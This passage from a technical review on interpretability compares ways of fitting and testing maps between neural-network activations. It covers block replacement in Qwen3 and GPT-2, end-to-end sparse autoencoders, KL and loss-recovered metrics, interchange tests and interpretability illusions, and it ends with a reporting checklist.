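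Their last experiment compared two measures of how much representations differ: the distance left after direct matching and the accuracy of the stitched network. They trained a linear probe on each representation to classify the images, then checked how well each measure tracked the difference in probe accuracy between two representations. When they compared blocks across networks, the rank correlations for stitched accuracy were between 0.89 and 0.98 in all six combinations of architecture and dataset. The correlations for distance ranged from 0.98 down to no significant correlation for ResNets trained on ImageNet. So even when the map is fitted by direct matching, running the rest of the network on its output can reveal differences that the distance misses.

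Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching for comparing representations. They still consider task-loss training useful for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar, since a stitch that fails even when trained on the task loss is fairly strong evidence of a mismatch. They tested only image classifiers.

### Replacing blocks of a language model

Yu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation*, compared the objectives in language models while keeping the form of the map fixed. They removed a few consecutive transformer blocks and replaced them with

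$$\hat y = h + Wh + b,$$

where $h$ is the activation entering the removed blocks. All the model's original weights stayed frozen. The source and target belong to the same model, so the direct-matching error doesn't come from one model knowing less than another. It comes from approximating the removed blocks, including their attention to other tokens, with an affine map on each position.

For Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 blocks, they replaced two blocks at a time, starting at block 7, 14 or 21 (counting from 0). They fitted every map on passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on other WikiText-2 articles and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels. The cross-entropies, in nats, were:

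| Fitting method | WikiText-2: 7 | 14 | 21 | LAMBADA: 7 | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks deleted, no map | 2.53 | 2.44 | 2.96 | 3.48 | 3.38 | 3.65 |
| Direct matching, ridge regression | 2.38 | 2.34 | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.53 |
| Direct matching, gradient descent | 2.39 | 2.36 | 2.71 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.65 |
| Task loss | 2.21 | 2.19 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.72 |
| Task loss, starting from ridge | 2.19 | 2.16 | 2.44 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
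| Output KL | 2.39 | 2.36 | 2.63 | 3.37 | 3.34 | 3.52 |
| Intact model | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The planned comparison was between task loss and direct matching by gradient descent, with the same number of updates on the same text. On WikiText-2, task loss gave a lower cross-entropy in all nine pairs of runs (three positions and three random orders of the training data), by an average of 0.190 nats. Its activations were nevertheless further from the true ones, and its output had a larger KL divergence from the intact model's. On LAMBADA, direct matching did better in all nine pairs, by averages of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.07 nats at the three positions.

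Ridge regression did better than gradient descent on the same kind of objective, so part of the WikiText-2 gap comes from unfinished training. The advantage of task loss over ridge is only 0.15 nats. On LAMBADA, both kinds of task-loss map did worse than deleting the blocks without replacing them.

Training on output KL gave nearly the same results as ridge regression. Averaged over the three positions, cross-entropy on WikiText-2 was 2.46 with KL training and 2.45 with ridge regression, and on LAMBADA it was 3.41 with both. The small-error argument would predict this if the sensitivity didn't vary much. However, the KL training was short (256 updates of one 256-token passage each), and its results might have improved with more data.

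#### The GPT-2 experiments

Yu and colleagues had earlier run a similar study on GPT-2 Small at five positions. When they replaced two blocks, cross-entropy on WikiText-2 was 3.32 to 3.35 with task-loss training and 3.64 to 3.67 with ridge regression, compared with 3.44 for the intact model. When they replaced four, the figures were 3.60 and 3.67 for task-loss training and 4.06 and 4.08 for ridge. On LAMBADA, ridge had the lower cross-entropy at all five positions, but the ranking by accuracy on each passage's last word reversed at only two. Choosing a different behavioural measure could therefore change the conclusion.

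Here, fitting the map to minimise output KL improved on ridge regression on WikiText-2, by 0.06 to 0.10 nats with two blocks replaced and by 0.19 to 0.24 nats with four. One possible reason is that errors are larger when one affine map replaces four blocks, so the argument that assumes small errors no longer holds.

The text used for fitting may matter as much as the objective. In a follow-up at one position, they fitted maps on web text instead of WikiText-2 and predicted that the loss on LAMBADA would come within 0.10 nats of the intact model's. The prediction narrowly failed, with a gap of 0.105 to 0.112 nats, but the gap for the ridge map fitted on WikiText-2 had been 0.36 nats. They couldn't establish which collection of web text these runs had used, so the result is hard to build on.

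#### How far the results reach

The reported 95% interval for the 0.190-nat advantage, 0.183 to 0.198, is narrow mainly because the three runs differ only in the order of the same 256 passages, taken from 21 articles. The interval doesn't cover variation between models or fitting texts. The experiments used one checkpoint of each model, one kind of map and one training length per model. Training on task loss also takes more computation per update than direct matching, so the two methods used different amounts of computation for the same number of updates. For GPT-2, the researchers chose the learning rate using only the task-loss runs and didn't record the exact model and data versions.

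The most important missing control is an intact model trained further on the same WikiText-2 passages. Without it, we can't tell how much of the task-loss advantage comes from replacing the missing blocks well and how much from adapting the model to Wikipedia's style.

### Better than the target

Replacing two blocks of Qwen3 with a map trained on task loss lowered the model's loss on WikiText-2 from 2.28 nats to 2.21 at block 7 and 2.19 at block 14. A map that reproduced the removed blocks exactly would have left the loss at 2.28, so the improvement is evidence that the map does something the original blocks didn't do. The same inference applies to the stitches that beat their image-classifier targets.

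In GPT-2 also, a map could get better at the task while getting worse at reproducing the target. Training on task loss, starting from the ridge map, lowered the cross-entropy on WikiText-2 at every position but raised the activation error. Yu and colleagues had predicted that maps with a smaller output KL would also have a lower task loss. Instead, the rank correlations between KL and loss ranged from −0.19 to −0.88, so the maps that stayed closer to the intact model's predictions tended to predict the text worse.

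A map trained on task loss may be enough for someone who wants a smaller model that predicts Wikipedia well, provided that its users stick to Wikipedia. But even a large improvement in task loss doesn't support the claim that a mapped activation has the same effect as the original. Testing that claim requires comparing the patched model's output with the target's own output on the same input, including its mistakes.

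### Training sparse autoencoders on the output

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to preserve the model's output. They reasoned that an SAE trained on squared error devotes much of its limited capacity to directions the model hardly uses. During training, they replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the frozen model, and minimised the KL divergence between the original and new outputs, plus the usual sparsity penalty. A second version adds the squared error at all later layers, but not at the SAE's own layer.

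They compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to the model:

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) | Error at later layers | Similar features from another random start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69 | 0.145 | Low | Yes |
| Output KL | 28 | 0.144 | Much higher | No |
| Output KL and later layers | 37 | 0.125 | Low | Yes |

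Training on output KL more than halved the number of latents needed for the same performance, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long. This gain doesn't conflict with KL and ridge performing about equally for Qwen3's affine maps, because the limit on active latents forces a trade-off between directions.

However, the model reached the same output through different activations at later layers, and SAEs trained from different random starts learned different features. Many reconstructions can apparently lead to the same predictions, and these all have the same output KL. Adding later-layer activations to the loss ruled out most of these alternatives but required slightly more active latents.

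Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then used a mixture for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

Recomputing $\alpha$ for each batch keeps the two parts equally large. A fixed weight can't guarantee this because the ratio between them varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers. This short final stage removed 20% to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy. It usually matched or beat using the mixture throughout training, except when only 20 latents could be active at once.

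Much of the damage from an ordinary SAE seems to have a simple cause, since a rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the improvement. Small corrections placed after the SAE also helped, but added almost nothing once Karvonen had fine-tuned the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the language model to suit a fixed SAE, which Karvonen found slightly less effective. Adjusting the model also makes the result harder to interpret, because the continuation is no longer the original target's.

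A lower output error didn't consistently make the SAEs more useful. On SAEBench, a set of tests that check whether latents correspond to known concepts, Karvonen's final stage improved some scores and lowered others. SAEs trained end to end from the start did worse on several tests than SAEs with a similar cross-entropy. Those tests may favour concepts that people can easily name over those the model uses, so the lower scores don't prove that the features are wrong.

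### What mixed objectives add

Karvonen also fine-tuned on KL alone. The loss on held-out text was virtually the same as with the mixture, but the squared error of the activations was significantly higher. This is some of the most direct evidence for a mixed objective, although it comes from one SAE in Gemma-2-2B.

Staying close to real activations matters because a change can produce the expected output through an unexpected mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example with two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network answer A. But in one case it does so only by switching on a hidden unit that is off for every natural A and B activation. If the network also receives a signal from the context, this unit can push it towards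 a third class even when the signal is too weak to affect a natural activation. A map fitted only to the output could have the same fault, and no test on the contexts used for fitting would reveal it.

Grant and colleagues tested a remedy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used distributed alignment search, a method that learns new coordinates for the activations so that some of them hold a chosen variable. To test these coordinates, the experimenter copies their values from one input's activation to another's and checks whether the output changes as predicted. The usual training objective depends only on the output. They added a penalty on the squared distance and the angle between the edited activation and an average of natural activations with the intended values. With a small weight on this penalty, the edited activations moved closer to the natural distribution and the edits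 succeeded as often as before.

Grant and colleagues also trained the coordinates on the activation penalty alone, in a synthetic ten-class task. Success on held-out classes was about the same as with the output objective (99.9% and 99.7%), but the distance from the natural distribution was less than a quarter as large. The coordinates also transferred better to a group of classes with different spacing. Across 30 fits, the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in how well the coordinates transferred. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing this distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

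Combining objectives can also make training easier. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, stitched DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both have 24 layers, and the map was a small nonlinear network. Fitting it to the activations at the cut left very small errors there, but much larger ones in the final features, especially when the cut came early. They therefore fitted it to the target's final features first and then trained it on the task loss. Accuracy on a satellite-image classification task was:

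| Training before the task loss | DINOv2 → SigLIP2, layer 2 | Layer 22 | SigLIP2 → DINOv2, layer 2 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 68.6% | 38.7% | 70.1% |
| Match activations at the cut | 33.1% | 70.3% | 35.8% | 72.1% |
| Match final features | 51.7% | 71.8% | 53.8% | 72.2% |

Training on task loss alone reached 25.1%, more because of poor optimisation than because of the objective. That run could have found the map that reached 51.7%, but gradient descent through 22 frozen layers didn't find it. The first stage made much less difference at late cuts, where the gradient passes through few layers.

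The final scores still measure performance on the task, not agreement with the target. Mai and colleagues' best stitches beat both original models, as well as versions of each model stitched to itself with the same kind of map. The researchers interpret this as combining the strengths of the two models. This makes the stitches attractive as image classifiers, but matching features first doesn't keep the final map faithful to the target once it is trained on the task loss.

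For affine maps between language models, the natural candidate is a loss that keeps all the relevant terms throughout training:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p) + \lambda\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 + \mu\sum_{l}\lVert \hat y^{(l)} - y^{(l)}\rVert^2 .$$

The support for training on a mixture of terms is indirect, since it comes from SAEs, image stitches and edits within a single model. Yu and colleagues tested output KL and direct matching separately but not together, so the LAMBADA results don't show whether a mixture would hold up better on unfamiliar text. A map trained on every term will also tend to score well on every term when the text is like its fitting text, so those scores are weaker evidence than they would be for a map trained on only one term.

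## Which tests show that a mapped activation does the same work?

A map can pass any single test of causal fidelity for the wrong reason, so several tests are needed to make a convincing case. The easiest tests compare the target model's next-token predictions with and without the patch. Harder tests change a fact in the source model's input and check whether the target model's output changes to match.

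### Agreement on the next token

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the patched model and the intact one rank the same token first. It ignores every other token. Suppose the target's own probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the first token is the one that actually comes next. Two different patches might give:

| Patched probabilities | Same top token? | Change in loss | KL (nats) |
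|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.01, 0.49 | Yes | 0 | 1.87 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | No | +0.02 | 0.0002 |

The first patch almost rules out a token that was nearly as likely as the target's top prediction. Top-1 agreement and the loss at this position don't change, but the KL divergence is $0.49\ln 49 - 0.01\ln 49 \approx 1.87$ nats. The second patch is almost harmless, but it fails on top-1 agreement.

Averaged over many positions, the loss would reflect some of the first patch's damage, because it rises by 3.9 nats whenever the second token comes next. If the text followed the target's own probabilities exactly, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL. Real text doesn't, so a patch can lower the loss while raising the KL, as the maps trained on task loss did. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions improve next-token prediction but have about 4.5 times the KL divergence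 of a standard SAE's. It attributes the high KL to sharper predictions, not to poor reconstruction. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that no altered version of a model can score better than the original when the score is KL to the original's output.

Increases in loss on some tokens can also cancel decreases on others when the loss is averaged. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of words already in the text. Replacing the head with a version that kept only this function recovered 82% of the head's effect on average loss. The figure was 45% when the researchers averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, which prevents cancellation.

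The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual choice, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{patched}})$, weights each token by its clean probability, so it heavily penalises a patch that nearly eliminates a token that was likely in the clean run. The reverse penalises a patch for making very unlikely tokens likely. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the patch changes both to 0.5, the usual KL is 0.69 nats and the reverse is 2.76. Regression maps often blur predictions in this way because they shrink weak activation directions, so the usual KL can make the error look fairly mild.

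### Loss recovered

Many SAE papers report cross-entropy recovered under the name "loss recovered". In the usual version, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes, the baseline run has zeros in place of the activations instead of their mean. Suppose the clean, patched and baseline losses are 3.0, 3.3 and 12.0 nats. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{12.0 - 3.3}{12.0 - 3.0} = 96.7\%.$$

Even with this nearly perfect-sounding result, the patch increases loss by 0.3 nats, which raises perplexity by 35%. Gemma 2 2B and 9B differed by only 0.16 nats in Chen and colleagues' stitching experiments, so the patch increases loss almost twice as much as replacing the 9B model with the 2B model would.

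The score is high mainly because replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss so much. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that a zero vector is unlike any activation the model normally computes and can disrupt how the model handles token positions, which makes whatever the zeros replaced seem more important than it is. If the baseline used the mean activation instead of zeros, and its loss were 7.0 instead of 12.0, the same patch would score 92.5%.

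Switching to KL doesn't fix this if the score still divides by the damage from zeros. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula that SAEBench uses:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{patched}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{zero}})}.$$

A patch with a KL divergence of 0.3 nats scores 96.7% if replacing the activation with zeros gives 9 nats. Readers need both raw values in nats to interpret the score.

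### Rare failures and untouched positions

A map that works perfectly on 99% of tokens but produces a KL divergence of 5 nats on the rest has an average KL of only 0.05 nats. The rare failures may matter most, for example if they all involve unusual names.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found large gaps of this kind when they tested circuits, which are small sets of model components that supposedly perform a task. They kept each circuit's activations, replaced everything outside it with activations from another prompt, and measured the KL from the full model on a million pairs of prompts:

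| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a date range with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Name the next parameter in a code comment | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Say who received an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst cases followed patterns. In the second task, seven of the ten worst used the same replacement prompt. In the third, they often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Reading a representation map's worst cases may reveal a similar pattern, and with it a feature the map has lost.

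Bounding the bad cases takes relatively few prompts. The largest KL from 59 independent prompts is at least as high as the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 fall below that percentile is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. Bounding the 99th percentile the same way takes 299 prompts. Tokens from the same text don't count as independent samples.

What a good score means also depends on how many positions are patched. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) study sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before the name of the person John gives something to. GPT-2 Small correctly supplies "Mary". Attention heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the name from its original position. By layer 8, the last position carries a signal about which of the two names to ignore. If we patch only that position, using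 a map that preserves this signal but loses both names, the model can still answer "Mary" because the heads copy the name from activations that were not patched.

Patching every position removes that shortcut. It also reduces the risk that a normally inactive part of the model will compensate for what the map lost. Makelov and colleagues mention such backup behaviour as a known cause of misleading patching results.

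### Reference points

A KL of 0.3 nats means little without something to compare it with. Four comparisons are particularly useful:

- **The target's own activation.** Passing it through the same patching code should give a KL of zero. Anything else points to a mistake in the code.
- **The mean activation.** If this gives 0.35 nats, a map that gives 0.3 adds almost nothing to a constant vector.
- **A mapped activation from the wrong prompt.** It has the typical length and direction of the map's outputs but the wrong content. A map that works should do much better with the right prompt.
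- **The same kind of map between two training runs of one model.** If even these runs give 0.25 nats, most of the 0.3 may come from the method and not from a difference between the models.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, used several such comparisons. They fitted a linear map from a layer of Pythia 160M to one in Pythia 410M, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and an $R^2$ of 0.88. They then had the larger model answer 396 questions that require combining several facts, and checked whether the correct answer appeared in its output:

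| Activations inserted into Pythia 410M | Correct answer appears |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Mapped | 0.3% |
| Mapped, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped from the wrong prompt | 0.5% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Random, of normal length | 0% |

The match between the first two rows shows that the patching code works. The map's outputs had an average length of 0.85 instead of 69 because Zhang and Xin had trained the map on activations scaled to unit length. But correcting the length hardly helped, so most of the failure must have another cause.

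Zhang and Xin think the poor result with wrong prompts suggests that the mapped activations carry something specific to their own prompt. The numbers don't support this, since the right prompts did no better. The percentages correspond to about one question for the mapped activations, three for the rescaled ones and two for the wrong-prompt ones. The task was also very hard for the model, which got only 35 questions right without any patch. A KL comparison would probably be more informative, because it could distinguish a slightly useful activation from a useless one even when neither produces the right answer.

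Even a good patched score may not support a claim about how a map works. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with nearly random decoder directions, and these came close to fully trained SAEs on patched loss and KL too, sometimes beating them.

### Interchange tests

Average KL can miss the loss of a particular fact if few test prompts depend on it. An interchange test changes that fact deliberately. Suppose we want to know whether a map carries over a number:

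1. Give the target model "Tom has 2 apples. He buys 3 more." The correct total is 5.
2. Give the source model "Tom has 12 apples."
3. Map the source's activations for this sentence and write them over the target's activations for its first sentence.
4. Let the target finish, and count a success only if it answers 15.
5. Repeat the test with the target's own activations for "Tom has 12 apples."

The last step provides a baseline. If the target's own activations also fail to produce 15, we can't tell from this test whether the map works. The target may not use the number in that form at that layer. If its own activations produce 15 and the mapped ones don't, the map is probably the cause.

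We should overwrite the activations at only some positions in the prompt. If we overwrote them at every position, the target's sentence would have no effect, and the test would become an ordinary patching test on the source's prompt. We should also check an answer that should stay the same, such as who has the apples. If the model outputs the right number but a name other than Tom, the map has not preserved the whole activation.

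Researchers should specify the expected answer before running a patching test. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports an interchange test within one 9-billion-parameter multimodal model. In one example, the model had reached an intermediate value of 2 and still had to add 3. The researchers inserted an activation from a problem whose intermediate value was 12 and whose final answer was 11. The predicted result was 12 + 3 = 15, which differs from both original answers, so neither an ineffective patch nor one that copied the other problem's answer could count as a success. None of the 384 interventions produced the predicted output, although 13 changed the answer. Had the researchers counted any change as a success, they would have reported a small effect in support of their hypothesis.

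*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) applies a similar standard to claims that a model component represents a variable. Changing the component in the model should have the same effect as changing the variable in a simple causal description of the task. For a representation map, a comparison with the target model's own activation is more direct, since the target model may not follow any simple description.

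A gentler version of the test adds only the mapped difference. If $h$ and $h'$ are the source's activations before and after the fact changes, and $y$ is the target's original activation, we insert

$$y + W(h' - h).$$

Subtracting one mapped activation from another cancels the map's constant term and any error common to both inputs. This helps test whether the map preserves the fact at all. But adding the difference to the target's activation, like steering, leaves most of that activation in place, so success doesn't show that the complete mapped activation would work.

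### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, builds the map itself from interchange tests. The method (MAS) learns a rotation for each network, along with an overall scaling factor, that gathers the information to be exchanged into the first $k$ coordinates. To transfer that information from network $j$ to network $i$, it computes

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = Q_i^{-1}\bigl[(I-D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\bigr],$$

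where $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ are the scaled rotations and $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The new activation therefore takes its first $k$ rotated coordinates from network $j$ and the others from network $i$. (If the networks have different widths, Grant adjusts the size of $D$.)

Training adjusts the rotations until network $i$ behaves as it should with the transferred information, while both networks' weights stay frozen. Training includes transfers in both directions between the networks and transfers between two inputs to the same network. The within-network transfers push the rotations to separate information that affects behaviour from everything else. The final score is the lowest accuracy in any direction on new interventions.

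Most of the experiments use small recurrent networks that read up to 20 tokens and then produce one response per token. If a network that has read three tokens receives the state of another that has read five, it should behave as though it had read five. Grant found that networks trained from different random starts could exchange this information. The alignment between networks was about as accurate as the alignment within a single network, which is a good example of a same-model reference point.

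The method also detected a difference that similarity scores had missed. A recurrent network and a small transformer trained on the same counting task looked fairly similar by CKA, but their states weren't interchangeable. The transformer recalculates the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so inserting a new count at one position doesn't change what it reads at the next step. The transformer's activations may still contain information about the count.

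Stitching was an easier test to pass than MAS. An ordinary stitch was almost perfect even with a rank-2 matrix, whereas MAS needed about four shared dimensions. A stitch replaces the target's whole activation, so it only needs to produce one adequate vector for each behaviour, and it can use parts of the source's activation that don't affect the source's own output. With MAS, the transferred part also has to work with the rest of the target's activation. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, because Grant trained and tested each stitch in one direction but scored MAS on its worse direction.

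Networks that learned different number tasks, such as counting and counting modulo 4, were harder to align than networks that learned the same task. In another comparison, one network's count aligned well with the number of operations remaining in an arithmetic network, but less well with that network's running total. An overall stitching score would not show which quantities the networks represent similarly.

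Grant also tried the method on versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to produce toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic models aligned better with each other than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic models aligned about equally well with both. This is only a proof of principle, with three fine-tuned models of each kind. Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity.

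A low MAS score doesn't rule out a successful affine map. Rotations and a single scaling factor can't stretch one direction more than another, so two networks that hold the same information at different relative strengths might align poorly. Restricting the map is still useful, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, sufficiently flexible maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. Interchange success is therefore informative only if the map is limited in some way or shown to work on new facts.

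### Patches that work through dormant directions

Even a successful interchange test can mislead when the patch replaces only some directions of an activation. Makelov and colleagues give a small example. A network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

The first value never affects the output. The second could affect it but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

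Now suppose the current input is 1 and we patch in information from an input of 5, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from $h_1$ and changes the output through $h_2$, which is normally inactive. It leaves $h_3$, which normally determines the output, unchanged. Judged by the output alone, the patch would wrongly appear to have found where the network represents its input.

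They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John sentences. They trained directions to carry the order of the names, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and one in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from later computation. In the table below, 100% in the middle column means that the patch removed the model's average preference for the correct name:

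| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means not connected to the three heads that copy the name. The MLP direction had a sizeable effect even though replacing the entire MLP activation did not move the output the intended way, and most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They could find an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

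Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these are facts about how distributed representations work, and that the test for an illusion would also reject good explanations. In the three-value network, they remove the disconnected part of the $h_3$ direction and calculate that the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8.

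This calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than unit length. If we rescale it, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But we also get 5 with the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. We therefore can't use the toy network to check whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the percentage of the preference removed can be misleading, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the preference without changing the answer. In GPT-2, though, the average preference was large, with odds of about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a real effect even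 though few answers switched.

Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues' separate experiment on factual recall trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so a direction can simply force one answer. The two groups still got similar results for the Mary and John sentences. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a direction in the residual stream switched about 70% of answers and one in the MLP switched 4%.

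The argument applies most directly to maps that transfer a few directions or a single component. Replacing the whole residual stream leaves no old coordinates to combine with the new ones, but the mapped vector may still contain values in normally inactive directions, especially if training rewarded only the target's output. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output. If patching a direction works but patching the whole component with real activations doesn't, the result is suspect.

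### Off-distribution activations

Grant and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond deliberately chosen directions. They compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: adding an average difference between classes, substituting SAE reconstructions, and exchanging learned coordinates between inputs. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than chance differences between natural samples would explain.

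Mixing two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Patching only some token positions may cause a similar problem, because each activation can be normal by itself while the combination never occurs in ordinary text.

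A difference that doesn't affect the output doesn't matter if the claim is only that the mapped activation produces the right output, but it could undermine a claim that the next few layers perform the same computation.

The more serious risk is an effect that appears only in some contexts. In the hidden-unit example described earlier, the model with the patched activation gives the intended answer while a context signal stays below 0.75, but switches to a third class above that. With a natural activation, the model wouldn't switch until the signal reached 1. Tests that use only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

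Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from the natural distribution and repeating the intervention in varied contexts. For a representation map, this could mean placing the same fact in a question, a story and a piece of code. A detector like the one Balogh and Jelasity used can test whether the mapped activations look natural. The target model's own activations on new text provide the baseline, since even these will differ somewhat from the detector's training data.

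### Reporting checklist

- State the layer, the patched positions, and how the map was fitted, including any use of the target's output.
- Give the clean and patched losses in nats, along with any normalised score and its baseline.
- Report KL from the clean to the patched distribution, with its mean, 95th and 99th percentiles, and the worst prompts.
- Run the target's own activations, the mean activation and mapped activations from wrong prompts through the same code. Add random errors of equal length, and a map between two runs of one model if they exist.
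- Test whole prompts that played no part in fitting, including some from a different kind of text.
- For interchange tests, specify the expected answer beforehand, compare with the target's own activation, and check that unrelated answers stay the same.
- Measure how unusual the mapped activations are, and compare the activations at later layers with the target's own.
- Where possible, include inputs that the source can't tell apart but the target can. For key and value maps, add the cosine of the attention outputs.
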